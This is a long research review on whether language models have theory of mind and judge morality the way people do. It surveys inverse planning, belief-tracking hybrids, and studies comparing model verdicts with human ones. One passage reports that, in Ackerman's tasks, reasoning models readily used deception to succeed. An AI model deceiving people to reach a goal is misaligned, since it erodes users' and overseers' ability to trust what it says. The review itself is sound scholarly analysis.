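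Houlihan and colleagues learned the weights from the predictions of 554 people and tested the model on those of another 1,512. The second group saw 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". Agreement was 0.854 on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure is lower when a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low. Agreement fell to 0.762 when they removed inverse planning, and to 0.663 when they assumed that players cared only about money.

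Those drops are fairly small, probably because a model can score well just by predicting that winners feel good and losers feel bad. A harder test is to predict how two players' emotions will differ after the same outcome. Given people's ratings of what each player cared about and expected, the full model scored 0.439 on this test, while the version without inverse planning scored 0.089 and the money-only version 0.116. So inferring why a player acted helps most when the outcome alone is a poor guide to how they feel.

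None of these scores measures whether the players would have felt what the model predicted. Houlihan and colleagues set out to reproduce people's intuitive theory of emotion, whether or not that theory is accurate. They also expected the photographs and job descriptions to evoke stereotypes. If observers assume that an engineer minds being cheated more than a city councillor does, a successful model will reproduce that assumption.

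### Hybrids that use a language model to read the story

A programmer can describe a gameshow with a few numbers, but most social situations come as conversation or prose. Several research groups have therefore built hybrid systems, in which a language model interprets the text and an explicit procedure tracks who believes what.

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested an early example, SymbolicToM, in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. In a story like those they used, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves the room, and Bob moves it to a box. When asked in May 2023 where Bob thinks Alice will look for it, both ChatGPT and GPT-3 answered "the box" instead of "the basket".

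SymbolicToM stores each character's beliefs as a graph, in which labelled links join items, as in "celery – is in – basket". It also stores graphs of what each character thinks the others believe. When Bob moves the celery, the program works out who saw the move and updates a graph only if every character whose beliefs it involves was a witness. Alice had left, so the celery stays in the basket in her own graph and in the graph of what Bob thinks she believes. To answer the question, the program selects the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes and gives the language model only the sentences that graph represents, along with the simpler question "Where is the celery?" With this method, GPT-3's accuracy on a standard set of such stories rose by 38 percentage points to 92%.

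Language models have improved a great deal since then, but explicit tracking still helped in 2026. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RecToM, which handles questions such as "Where does Elizabeth think Isabella thinks Jacob will look?" RecToM builds a record of the story as Elizabeth would know it, then builds Isabella's record using only Elizabeth's, and Jacob's using only Isabella's. It then only has to find where the object is in Jacob's record. The table compares RecToM with the same language models using chain of thought alone. Hi-ToM contains stories with up to four layers of belief, and FanToM contains conversations that people join and leave.

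| Language model | Hi-ToM, chain of thought | Hi-ToM, RecToM | FanToM, chain of thought | FanToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 100% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.3% | 98.5% | 83.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5% | 100% | 81.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0% | 99.5% | 68.8% | 86.1% |

Lei and colleagues then removed parts of RecToM to see which ones improved accuracy. When they let the language model update the records itself, instead of using fixed code, GPT-5.4's accuracy didn't change, and no model lost more than 1.5 points. When they replaced the records of facts with a running list of the events each character had observed, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 7 points for GPT-5.4 and by more than 11 for Gemma-4. The gain seems to come mostly from writing down the state of the world as each character sees it. But RecToM used about eleven times as many tokens per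 Hi-ToM question as GPT-5.4 did with chain of thought alone.

The benchmarks also suit the method. Hi-ToM's task description includes the rules that everyone notices when someone enters or leaves a room and that only the participants know about a private conversation. No such description exists for an office kitchen, so somebody has to decide whether Mara looked at the lid.

SymbolicToM and RecToM work forwards, from what a character witnessed to what she believes. Neither is designed to reason backwards from the hidden box to what Mara knew. AutoToM, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automates inverse planning itself. Given the fridge story, it would work roughly as follows:

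1. A language model picks out the observable facts, such as that Mara ate the noodles and hid the box.
2. The program proposes which mental states matter, perhaps her belief about whose noodles they were. The language model suggests a few possible values for each.
3. The language model estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as the chance that she would eat the noodles if she thought they were for everyone.
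4. The program combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state, such as her hunger, or takes earlier events into account, and repeats the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM achieves state-of-the-art results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks without anyone designing a model for each by hand. AutoToM scores a candidate model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for each extra mental state. This scoring deserves some suspicion, because a model can be certain and wrong, and the score would not reveal the error.

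### Who chooses the variables

Every explicit model depends on a list of possibilities, and the choice of list can determine its conclusion. The calculation for Mara allowed for two possibilities. Suppose that she had also brought noodles that day, in an identical box, and might have mistaken the colleague's for her own. Suppose too that the three possibilities are equally probable beforehand, and that someone who thinks the food is hers has a 0.9 chance of eating it and a 0.05 chance of hiding the box. The probability of an honest mistake of either kind, after Mara hides the box, is then 0.63 instead of 0.44. Most of that change comes from the prior probabilities, because two of the three possibilities are innocent, where before it was one of two. Equal priors are therefore not neutral, because they depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities.

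Researchers also have to decide what to combine or leave out. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, models when an AI system should reason about an opponent's mind at all. One variable, "sophistication", combines the abilities to reason about what others think, recognise what kind of game is being played, and model the opponent accurately. Gurney calls this a simplification and gives reasons for it. Because the model is written down, critics can see exactly where the three abilities are merged and argue that they should be separate, but the model itself cannot show whether those critics are right.

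Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, point out that each probabilistic model so far covers a particular agent doing a particular task. A model of someone in a maze includes the fact that walls are solid, which has nothing to do with minds. They propose putting the general assumptions about minds into a programming language called memo, with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Researchers can use these terms to model each new situation. This would make it easier to check the claim that a system has a unified model of minds, because an inspector could see whether the judgement of blame and the prediction about the box both use the same account of Mara's belief. Someone would still have to write the program for the fridge and choose what goes into it.

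### What stays hidden, and what can still be wrong

AutoToM uses a language model to choose which possibilities to consider and to estimate the probabilities, which brings back some of the opacity that explicit models were meant to remove. An inspector could see that the program used 0.8 as the chance of Mara eating shared noodles, but not why the language model produced that number. The word "leftovers" might have raised it. If the language model never suggested that Mara mistook the box for her own, the calculation would leave out that possibility without warning.

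A hybrid is still easier to check than a language model working alone. It breaks one large judgement into smaller ones that a person can assess separately, and the person can also verify how the program combined them. When RecToM fails, Lei and colleagues can often find the faulty step. In FanToM, for instance, the language model sometimes treated a person who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it. Someone checking the record can correct that entry, even though the record doesn't show why the language model made the error.

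A model can also be fully readable and still be wrong about people. Inverse planning assumes that people act more or less sensibly given what they believe and want. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios for their first experiment but left five out of the analysis because the behaviour didn't fit that assumption. They also suggest that people may overestimate one another's rationality. If so, a model could match human judgements very closely and make the same error. Mara may have grabbed the nearest box while thinking about a meeting, with no belief about whose it was. A model that includes only the two original beliefs would still divide all the probability between them.

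The explicit rules sometimes disagree with ordinary readers. Sclar and colleagues describe a template from the benchmark they used. Ethan is in the front yard, where an object is in a basket. He goes into the kitchen, and then Oliver, still in the front yard, moves the object to another container. According to the benchmark, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. In a small study, 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat and the container was a box. Only 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the container was a pantry, because readers assume that a pantry is in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen the apple arrive. A belief tracker that followed the benchmark's rule would be marked correct for an answer that most of those readers rejected. Someone inspecting the tracker could at least find the cause in its graphs, which would have no link between the pantry and the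 kitchen.

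## Studies that compare AI verdicts with human verdicts

Most researchers who test a language model on social questions look only at its final answers. They ask the model and a group of people the same questions, then measure how closely the model's answers match the people's.

### Ratings of moral acts

In a well-known early study, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the morality of acts ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, which suggested that models might sometimes stand in for human participants in structured tasks like this one. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

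In a newer study of the same kind, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 727 Americans to rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios came from the 2023 study. The researchers wrote the other half by rewording those originals and changing morally relevant facts, such as how much harm the act caused or whether the person intended it. Across all 144 scenarios, the models' correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, to 0.97 for GPT-5. Because GPT-3.5's correlation was already so high, there was very little room for newer models to improve on this measure.

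### Why a high correlation can hide disagreement

A correlation ignores how far apart two sets of ratings are, as long as they rise and fall together. Suppose people and a model rate five acts from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fine):

| Act | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The model's rating is always half the human rating plus 2.5, so the correlation is 1, but the ratings differ by one point on average. If an app calls an act acceptable when it scores 3.5 or more, the human ratings make only D and E acceptable, while the model's ratings also make B and C acceptable, so the verdicts differ on two of the five acts.

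Correlations also come out high when a test mixes very good acts with very bad ones. Suppose people rate six acts −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and a crude system gives −3 to every bad act and 3 to every good one. The correlation is 0.96, about as high as the published results. This system separates good acts from bad ones but doesn't rank the acts within each group, so it would rate taking a colleague's lunch and taking his savings as equally wrong.

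*ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (2025), by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high again. But according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model gave only 9 different scores across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values.

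The count of 52 needs care because any two groups of people will also differ a little. Dillion and colleagues (2026) randomly split their human raters in half 1,000 times. The two halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average, and this difference was statistically significant every time. How much a gap matters therefore depends on its size, which a count does not show. The repeated scores are harder to attribute to ordinary differences between groups, since they mean that the models treated some situations as equal when people clearly distinguished them.

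The 2026 study also reports mean squared error, which does depend on the size of the gaps. It was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. The square roots give typical errors of roughly 1.4, 1.0 and 0.75 points on the nine-point scale. So GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen's ratings were closer to people's.

Dillion and colleagues found no overall tendency for the newer models to be too harsh or too lenient, and they suggest that these models may capture human judgement better than the ones Grizzard tested. But this test could easily miss the pattern Grizzard found, because a model that rates good acts a point too high and bad acts a point too low has an average bias of zero.

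### Moral answers judged side by side

Other researchers ask people to judge the answers directly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions of the test that Allen and his co-authors had proposed, using ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, was or was not wrong. Raters chose the best human passages from those written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. GPT-4 wrote the others, with a limit of 600 characters so that length would not reveal their source.

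The final sample was 286 American adults. At first they didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and they answered questions such as which author was more virtuous and which passage they agreed with more. They favoured GPT-4 on almost every question. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and participants identified it more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

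These preferences are weak evidence about verdicts. In the robbery example, both passages call the act wrong, so anyone who preferred one of them was responding to how it argued the point. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. *A moral Turing test*, a later study with variants of GPT-3.5, also points to wording. It found that features such as formal reasoning cues and cost-benefit language were linked to both people's guesses about the source and their agreement with the answers.

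Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with an expert rather than with undergraduates. The expert was the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American reports that 900 people recruited online judged GPT-4o's advice to be slightly more moral and trustworthy than the column's. These ratings measure perceived expertise. Readers write to the column about hard problems, so there is often no agreed answer to check the advice against. Appiah's columns are also public, so GPT-4o may have trained on many of them and learned partly from his advice.

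### Scores on theory-of-mind tests

False-belief tasks have agreed answers. Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new ones for *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. A model that always named the original hiding place would therefore score zero. GPT-4, now an old model, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, and the even older GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

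James Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), and *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. GPT-4 scored close to 100% on a test of understanding hints. It beat people on that test and on stories that require explaining why a character said something untrue or odd. It did much worse at recognising a faux pas, an awkward remark that someone makes without meaning harm. In a typical story, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's party, forgetting that the party is a surprise. GPT-4 scored about 60% on such stories, while people scored about 90%. It often noticed that a remark could offend but failed to conclude that the speaker hadn't known or remembered the relevant fact.

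The main faux pas question asked whether the speaker knew or remembered the fact that made the remark inappropriate. The right answer was always no, so a system that answers "no" to everything gets full marks. Strachan and colleagues found that LLaMA2, a model from Meta, outperformed people on this test, and their follow-up work suggested that it simply tended to answer that speakers didn't know.

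Holl-Etten and colleagues gave GPT-4 an adult version of the faux pas test in November 2023, and its accuracy was close to that of humans. They asked six questions about each awkward remark, including why the speaker made it and how the other person felt, and two raters marked the answers using the test's manual. Shapira and colleagues had found 74% with their own stories. GPT-4's results on tests of the same ability ranged from about 60% to nearly human, depending on the stories, questions and marking, so a claim that a model matches people on theory of mind needs to name the test.

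Holl-Etten and colleagues also counted hedges such as "maybe", which appeared in up to 42% of GPT-4's answers. They wanted to know whether the model could help autistic people interpret social situations, and point out that these users benefit most from clear answers. A hedged answer can be correct according to the manual but of little help to someone who needs to know whether to apologise.

### How much of the field measures verdicts

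Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and mid-2025. They counted what each paper had tested:

| What the researchers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked the model for moral verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
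| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Assessed whether verdicts were within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Tested whether the justifications had grounded the verdicts | 0 |

Researchers asked for reasons in nearly half of the papers in the sample, but none checked whether those reasons had led to the verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues also object that, in all but perhaps one of the papers, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts and put them in a short story. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. The story of Mara has this fault. It mentions the name on the lid because the name matters, but an assistant reading a week of office messages would have to notice it among hundreds of irrelevant details. The assistant might also need to ask Mara what she had thought, and only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether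 a model could tell that it needed more information.

### What a match can and cannot establish

A close match shows that a model can predict how people will judge familiar kinds of cases, which is useful however it produces the predictions. For example, a researcher could use a model to check a questionnaire before paying anyone to answer it. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario had a correlation of 0.81 with people's own ratings.

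Agreement with human verdicts is less useful as a prediction if the model has seen the test before. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of cases, and newer models may have trained on the widely available ones. In the 2026 study, the models' correlations with people were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones, and their average error was not reliably higher on the new ones. Memorising the exact test items therefore can't explain most of the agreement. But each new scenario was a variation on an old one, so the result is weaker evidence about situations unlike anything in the published tests. Experiments that alter familiar tasks more sharply have produced some clear failures.

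Dillion and colleagues also compared models with an international survey on family values, whose organisers released the data after the models' training had ended. The models predicted the average answer to each of 36 questions in each of 32 countries. Correlations were much lower than for the moral scenarios, at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the drop may come from the questions, which don't range from heroism to assault as the scenarios do. Accuracy also varied between countries. GPT-4.1's predictions for the United States were among its most accurate, and its predictions for Japan were among its least accurate.

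An average rating can also differ from what many people think. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes a scenario in which smugglers threaten a company's employees, and handing over one employee would save the rest. About 30% of people rated this 1 out of 7, the lowest possible moral rating, while 33% rated it 5 or higher, so no single rating could have matched the human answers. ChatGPT gave it a 2 and Claude Sonnet a 3.

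Researchers have tried to recover such divisions by asking a model the same question hundreds of times, but its answers vary much less than people's do. Dillion and colleagues found that asking the model directly what share of people would choose each rating generally works better. This improves estimates for the group but doesn't make the model good at predicting individuals. When they gave Llama the age, sex, religion and other details of real survey participants and asked it to answer as each one, its answers correlated with the participants' own at only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

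The models are also not very good at warning users about their own errors. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, but its confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (correlation −0.02). A user who gets a confident answer about Mara can infer that most people would probably agree with one another about her, but not that the model agrees with them.

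Matching verdicts also don't reveal the mechanism behind them, even in tests that require more than answering questions about a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who repeatedly chooses to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to players and anticipated their reactions, so players did best by predicting its next move. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less unless it was instructed to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, which raised its earnings to about the human level.

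The instruction plausibly helped GPT-4.1 by making it think about its opponent, since the model's predictions were better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned far more with the instruction, but its predictions were less accurate than coin flips. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped Gemini just by making its choices less repetitive. Gemini's improved payoffs alone therefore don't show that it understood its opponent better.

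## Experiments that change the scenario

Experimenters can check whether a system responds to the right reasons by giving it versions of a story that differ in one respect. If it judges Mara by what she believed, its verdict should change when her belief changes, but not when only the wording does.

One pair of stories is often not enough, because changing what Mara believes usually means changing other words as well. Experimenters can address this by varying her belief and the wording independently. Mara takes "leftovers" in one story and "a free sample" in another, and each story has a version in which she thinks the food is for everyone and a version in which she knows it isn't. A system that relies only on the word "leftovers" can't get all four right.

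Experimenters also have to allow for chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model excuses Mara half the time, it will typically excuse her in 45 to 55 of 100 runs. A change in the rate after rewording is evidence of an effect only if it is clearly larger than this chance variation.

Tomer Ullman applied this logic to false-belief stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). For example, if the containers in a story are transparent, the character can see where the object is and no longer has a false belief. Models at the time often still gave the answer to the familiar version. Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a broader set of stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The models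 in both studies are now old, and researchers have since used harder tests.

### Fruit and films

A system might handle every altered story correctly and still use a different shortcut for each kind of story. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for a single account of how minds produce behaviour. They argue that theory of mind is literally a theory, and that it should therefore have three properties:

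- **Coherence:** it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
- **Abstractness:** it works the same way in situations that look different but have the same structure.
- **Consistency:** it is the same theory whether one predicts an action from a mental state or infers a mental state from an action.

In a test of coherence, a character called Jason stands in the corner of a room, next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both. The question is which container he will open.

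There are 9 possible pairs of beliefs, 3 possible sets of desires and 9 possible pairs of actual contents, so 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 cases. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all of them and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. The actual contents shouldn't affect the prediction, because he can't see them.

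A rule that always predicted "box" would be right in 85% of cases. GPT-4o was doing something more complex, because its answers agreed more closely with a rule-based model that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking than with that simple rule or with versions of the model that left out one or more of its parts. On this evidence, GPT-4o's predictions might well come from a coherent theory of mind.

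The researchers then rewrote every case. The character is now at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Genres replace fruit and waiting replaces walking, so each case about containers has an exact counterpart about films. The full model again fitted GPT-4o's predictions best, though less well than before. Muchovej and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the character's action and had it infer what he believed or wanted. They then measured how well its answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching cases in the other:

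| GPT-4o's answers about | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he wants | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and wants, together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

A system with one abstract theory should score close to 1 on every row. GPT-4o came reasonably close for beliefs, but its inferences about which fruit the character liked barely predicted its inferences about films.

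The two worlds may be less equivalent than their logic suggests. Someone who would cross a room for a better apple might not wait another 85 minutes for a better film, so people's predictions might not match perfectly either. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use human answers as the standard, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.48. The difference in time and effort is a less convincing explanation for the 0.18, because a character who puts up with a long wait has, if anything, shown more clearly what he wants.

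GPT-4o may have had one theory for fruit and another for films, but it should still have been consistent within each world. For example, a system that predicts Mara is more likely to hide the box if she knows whose noodles they are should treat the hidden box as evidence that she knows. Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions to calculate what it should infer, and compared the result with its actual inferences. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o a belief or desire it had inferred and tested whether it predicted the action it had just explained.

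GPT-4o scored below the ceiling on both checks in both worlds. The researchers conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences. Those scores alone can't establish that, but the mismatch is evidence against GPT-4o using a single theory for both.

All these results come from one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested that November. They expect other models to perform similarly, because earlier work found that language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities. There doesn't appear to be a published rerun on 2026 models, so it's unclear whether newer systems have a more unified model of minds.

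### Planting a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models by reversing the false-belief task, so that the model has to cause a false belief instead of reporting one. For example, the goal might be for Liam to believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. It could bring Liam into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move it to the lobby. Harder goals involve what one character believes about another's belief, or require several beliefs at once.

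The researchers placed each of 120 goals in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), making 600 tasks. The setting changes the names of rooms and objects but not the solution. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had first passed two easy tasks. The comparison is rough because the participants dragged items around a screen, whereas the models worked in text.

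GPT-5's success rate varied more across the five settings than people's did. Its standard deviation, calculated from the variances that Slater and colleagues report, was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. They suggest that the models may lack the single general ability that people seem to have, and may rely more on associations between words. But with only 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could make a success rate of 80% vary by three or four points. It is plausible that GPT-5 is more sensitive to context than people are, but these figures are not strong evidence for it.

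Another of their results bears more directly on whether GPT-5 uses the same model of minds to answer questions and to act. Each task had a second version, in which the model read a story where the same goal was achieved and answered questions about who believed what. Among the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 failed the questions on 102, yet it achieved 74 of those 102 goals (73%) when it could act. It achieved 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly. GPT-5 was therefore only slightly less likely to produce a set of beliefs if it had failed the questions about them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the corresponding figures were 31% and 52%, a much clearer link. If GPT-5 used the same model of minds for both, it should have failed both versions of a task more often, unless most of its failures were careless slips. Slater and colleagues think that training models to act as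 agents may have made them better at tasks in that format.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, also had models act on what they and others know instead of describing it. Models that reason before answering succeeded, and readily used deception to do so. Mental load affected performance on the tasks about other minds, which Ackerman takes as suggestive evidence that the models hold representations of mental states in something like a limited working memory.

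These successes make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat the answers to familiar stories. They don't overturn the result about fruit and films, because neither study tested whether a model's predictions and inferences are consistent with each other across two worlds with the same structure.

### Feelings that shouldn't matter

Smelling something foul doesn't give a person less reason to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant experiences like this change language models' moral choices. They put a short story before each moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later". Ten stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), ten neutral (getting ready for work) and ten unpleasant (a bad smell). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because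 grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

Shaw and colleagues report that these distractors could shift moral judgements by more than 30%, even in clear-cut cases. That figure comes from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its average probability of choosing the right action fell by that much after an unpleasant story, but it also fell after neutral and pleasant ones. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by only a little over 10 points in the most affected model. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any text before the question.

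The researchers also had models judge other people's conduct, with the story in the model's general instructions. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones made Qwen3-4B, another small model, over 15 points more likely to answer "It's wrong". GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, showed no reliable change on these questions.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to moral situations while keeping the action the same. Seven models rated actions as more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and these shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. The shifts were smaller in more capable models. People who judged the same material showed no systematic shift of this kind.

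These shifts are less obviously mistakes, because a person's feelings can be evidence about her motives. If Mara felt gleeful while eating the noodles, a reader might reasonably suspect that she knew whose they were. Saim and Jiang also found that remorse, a negative emotion, made actions more acceptable to the models. They call this paradoxical, but people often count remorse in someone's favour. The result is worrying because people who saw the same cases didn't treat the emotions as relevant in this way.

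Some context clearly should affect moral judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added information about consequences, emotions or relationships to a choice between following and breaking a moral rule. Most models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and information about consequences had the largest effect on average. A model whose answers never changed with context would be worse, but no one can tell whether a shift of 5 points is too small or 15 too large without deciding how much the added facts should matter.

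### Yes or no, first or second

Changes to the form of a question are easier to interpret because they add no facts. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to a range of language models. People are known to have an omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing over acting, and the models' bias was stronger.

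A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and uncovered a bias that the people didn't share. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" meant the opposite choice. Suppose that Mara realises her mistake and wants advice. "Should I own up?" and "Should I keep quiet?" present the same choice, so a consistent adviser who answers "no" to one will answer "yes" to the other. A model with this bias might answer "no" to either, so its advice would depend on which question she asked. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the models' biases persisted in more naturalistic cases.

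Such biases can also mislead researchers studying what a model values. An earlier study by Takemoto presented language models with thousands of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, and reported what kinds of people the models preferred to save. Oh and Demberg reran the study with LLaMa2-7B and got almost the same results. But when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed.

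Oh and Demberg traced part of the problem to how Takemoto's program had generated the dilemmas. The option that spared pets over humans, for instance, appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as it appeared as Case 2. LLaMa2 tended to answer "Case 1" whatever the case contained, so it seemed to value pets above people. When they balanced the dilemmas, some models showed no clear preference on several dimensions. One version of OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time.

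Larger models were steadier but still unreliable. LLaMa3.1-70B changed 20% of its answers when the labels became letters, and 11% when the instruction ended in a question mark. These models are all old now. Oh and Demberg found that accuracy stayed high across prompts when a case involved no conflict between values. This suggests a milder reading of the failures on dilemmas: someone with no real preference between two terrible options might also be swayed by which one comes first, and the mistake would then be to treat her choice as a sign of her values.

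### Ranking wrongs

Suppose a system judges stealing a lunch to be worse than lying about it, lying about it to be worse than gossiping about the victim, and gossiping to be worse than stealing. Each judgement might sound reasonable alone, but no ranking could produce all three, because a ranking has to be transitive. If x is at least as bad as y, and y is at least as bad as z, then x must be at least as bad as z.

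*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for transitivity, using one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to say which violation was worse. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the two sentences in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability of each answer directly, with the models' reasoning switched off.

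In the table, P(x,y) is the probability that the model judges x worse than y.

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | Some ranking exists such that P(x,y) is at least 0.5 whenever it puts x above y | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | The same, with at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The model could be drawing a different transitive ranking each time | 13 of 60 |

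The last standard allows a model to reflect several reasonable moral outlooks, but it still constrains the probabilities. If stealing always ranks above lying and lying always ranks above gossip, every ranking in the mixture must put stealing above gossip, so that pair can't have a probability of 0.5. In general, P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) can't exceed 1. In this example it would be 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

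Thirty-six sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) possible patterns of 21 choices correspond to a ranking, so a system that chose at random would meet the loose standard about once in 400 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting it in 10 of its 12 sets and the 0.9 standard in six.

However, swapping which sentence came first changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it second least bad. A tendency to choose the first sentence could even produce a consistent ranking if the sentences always appeared in the same order of principles, and swapping them would then reverse that ranking.

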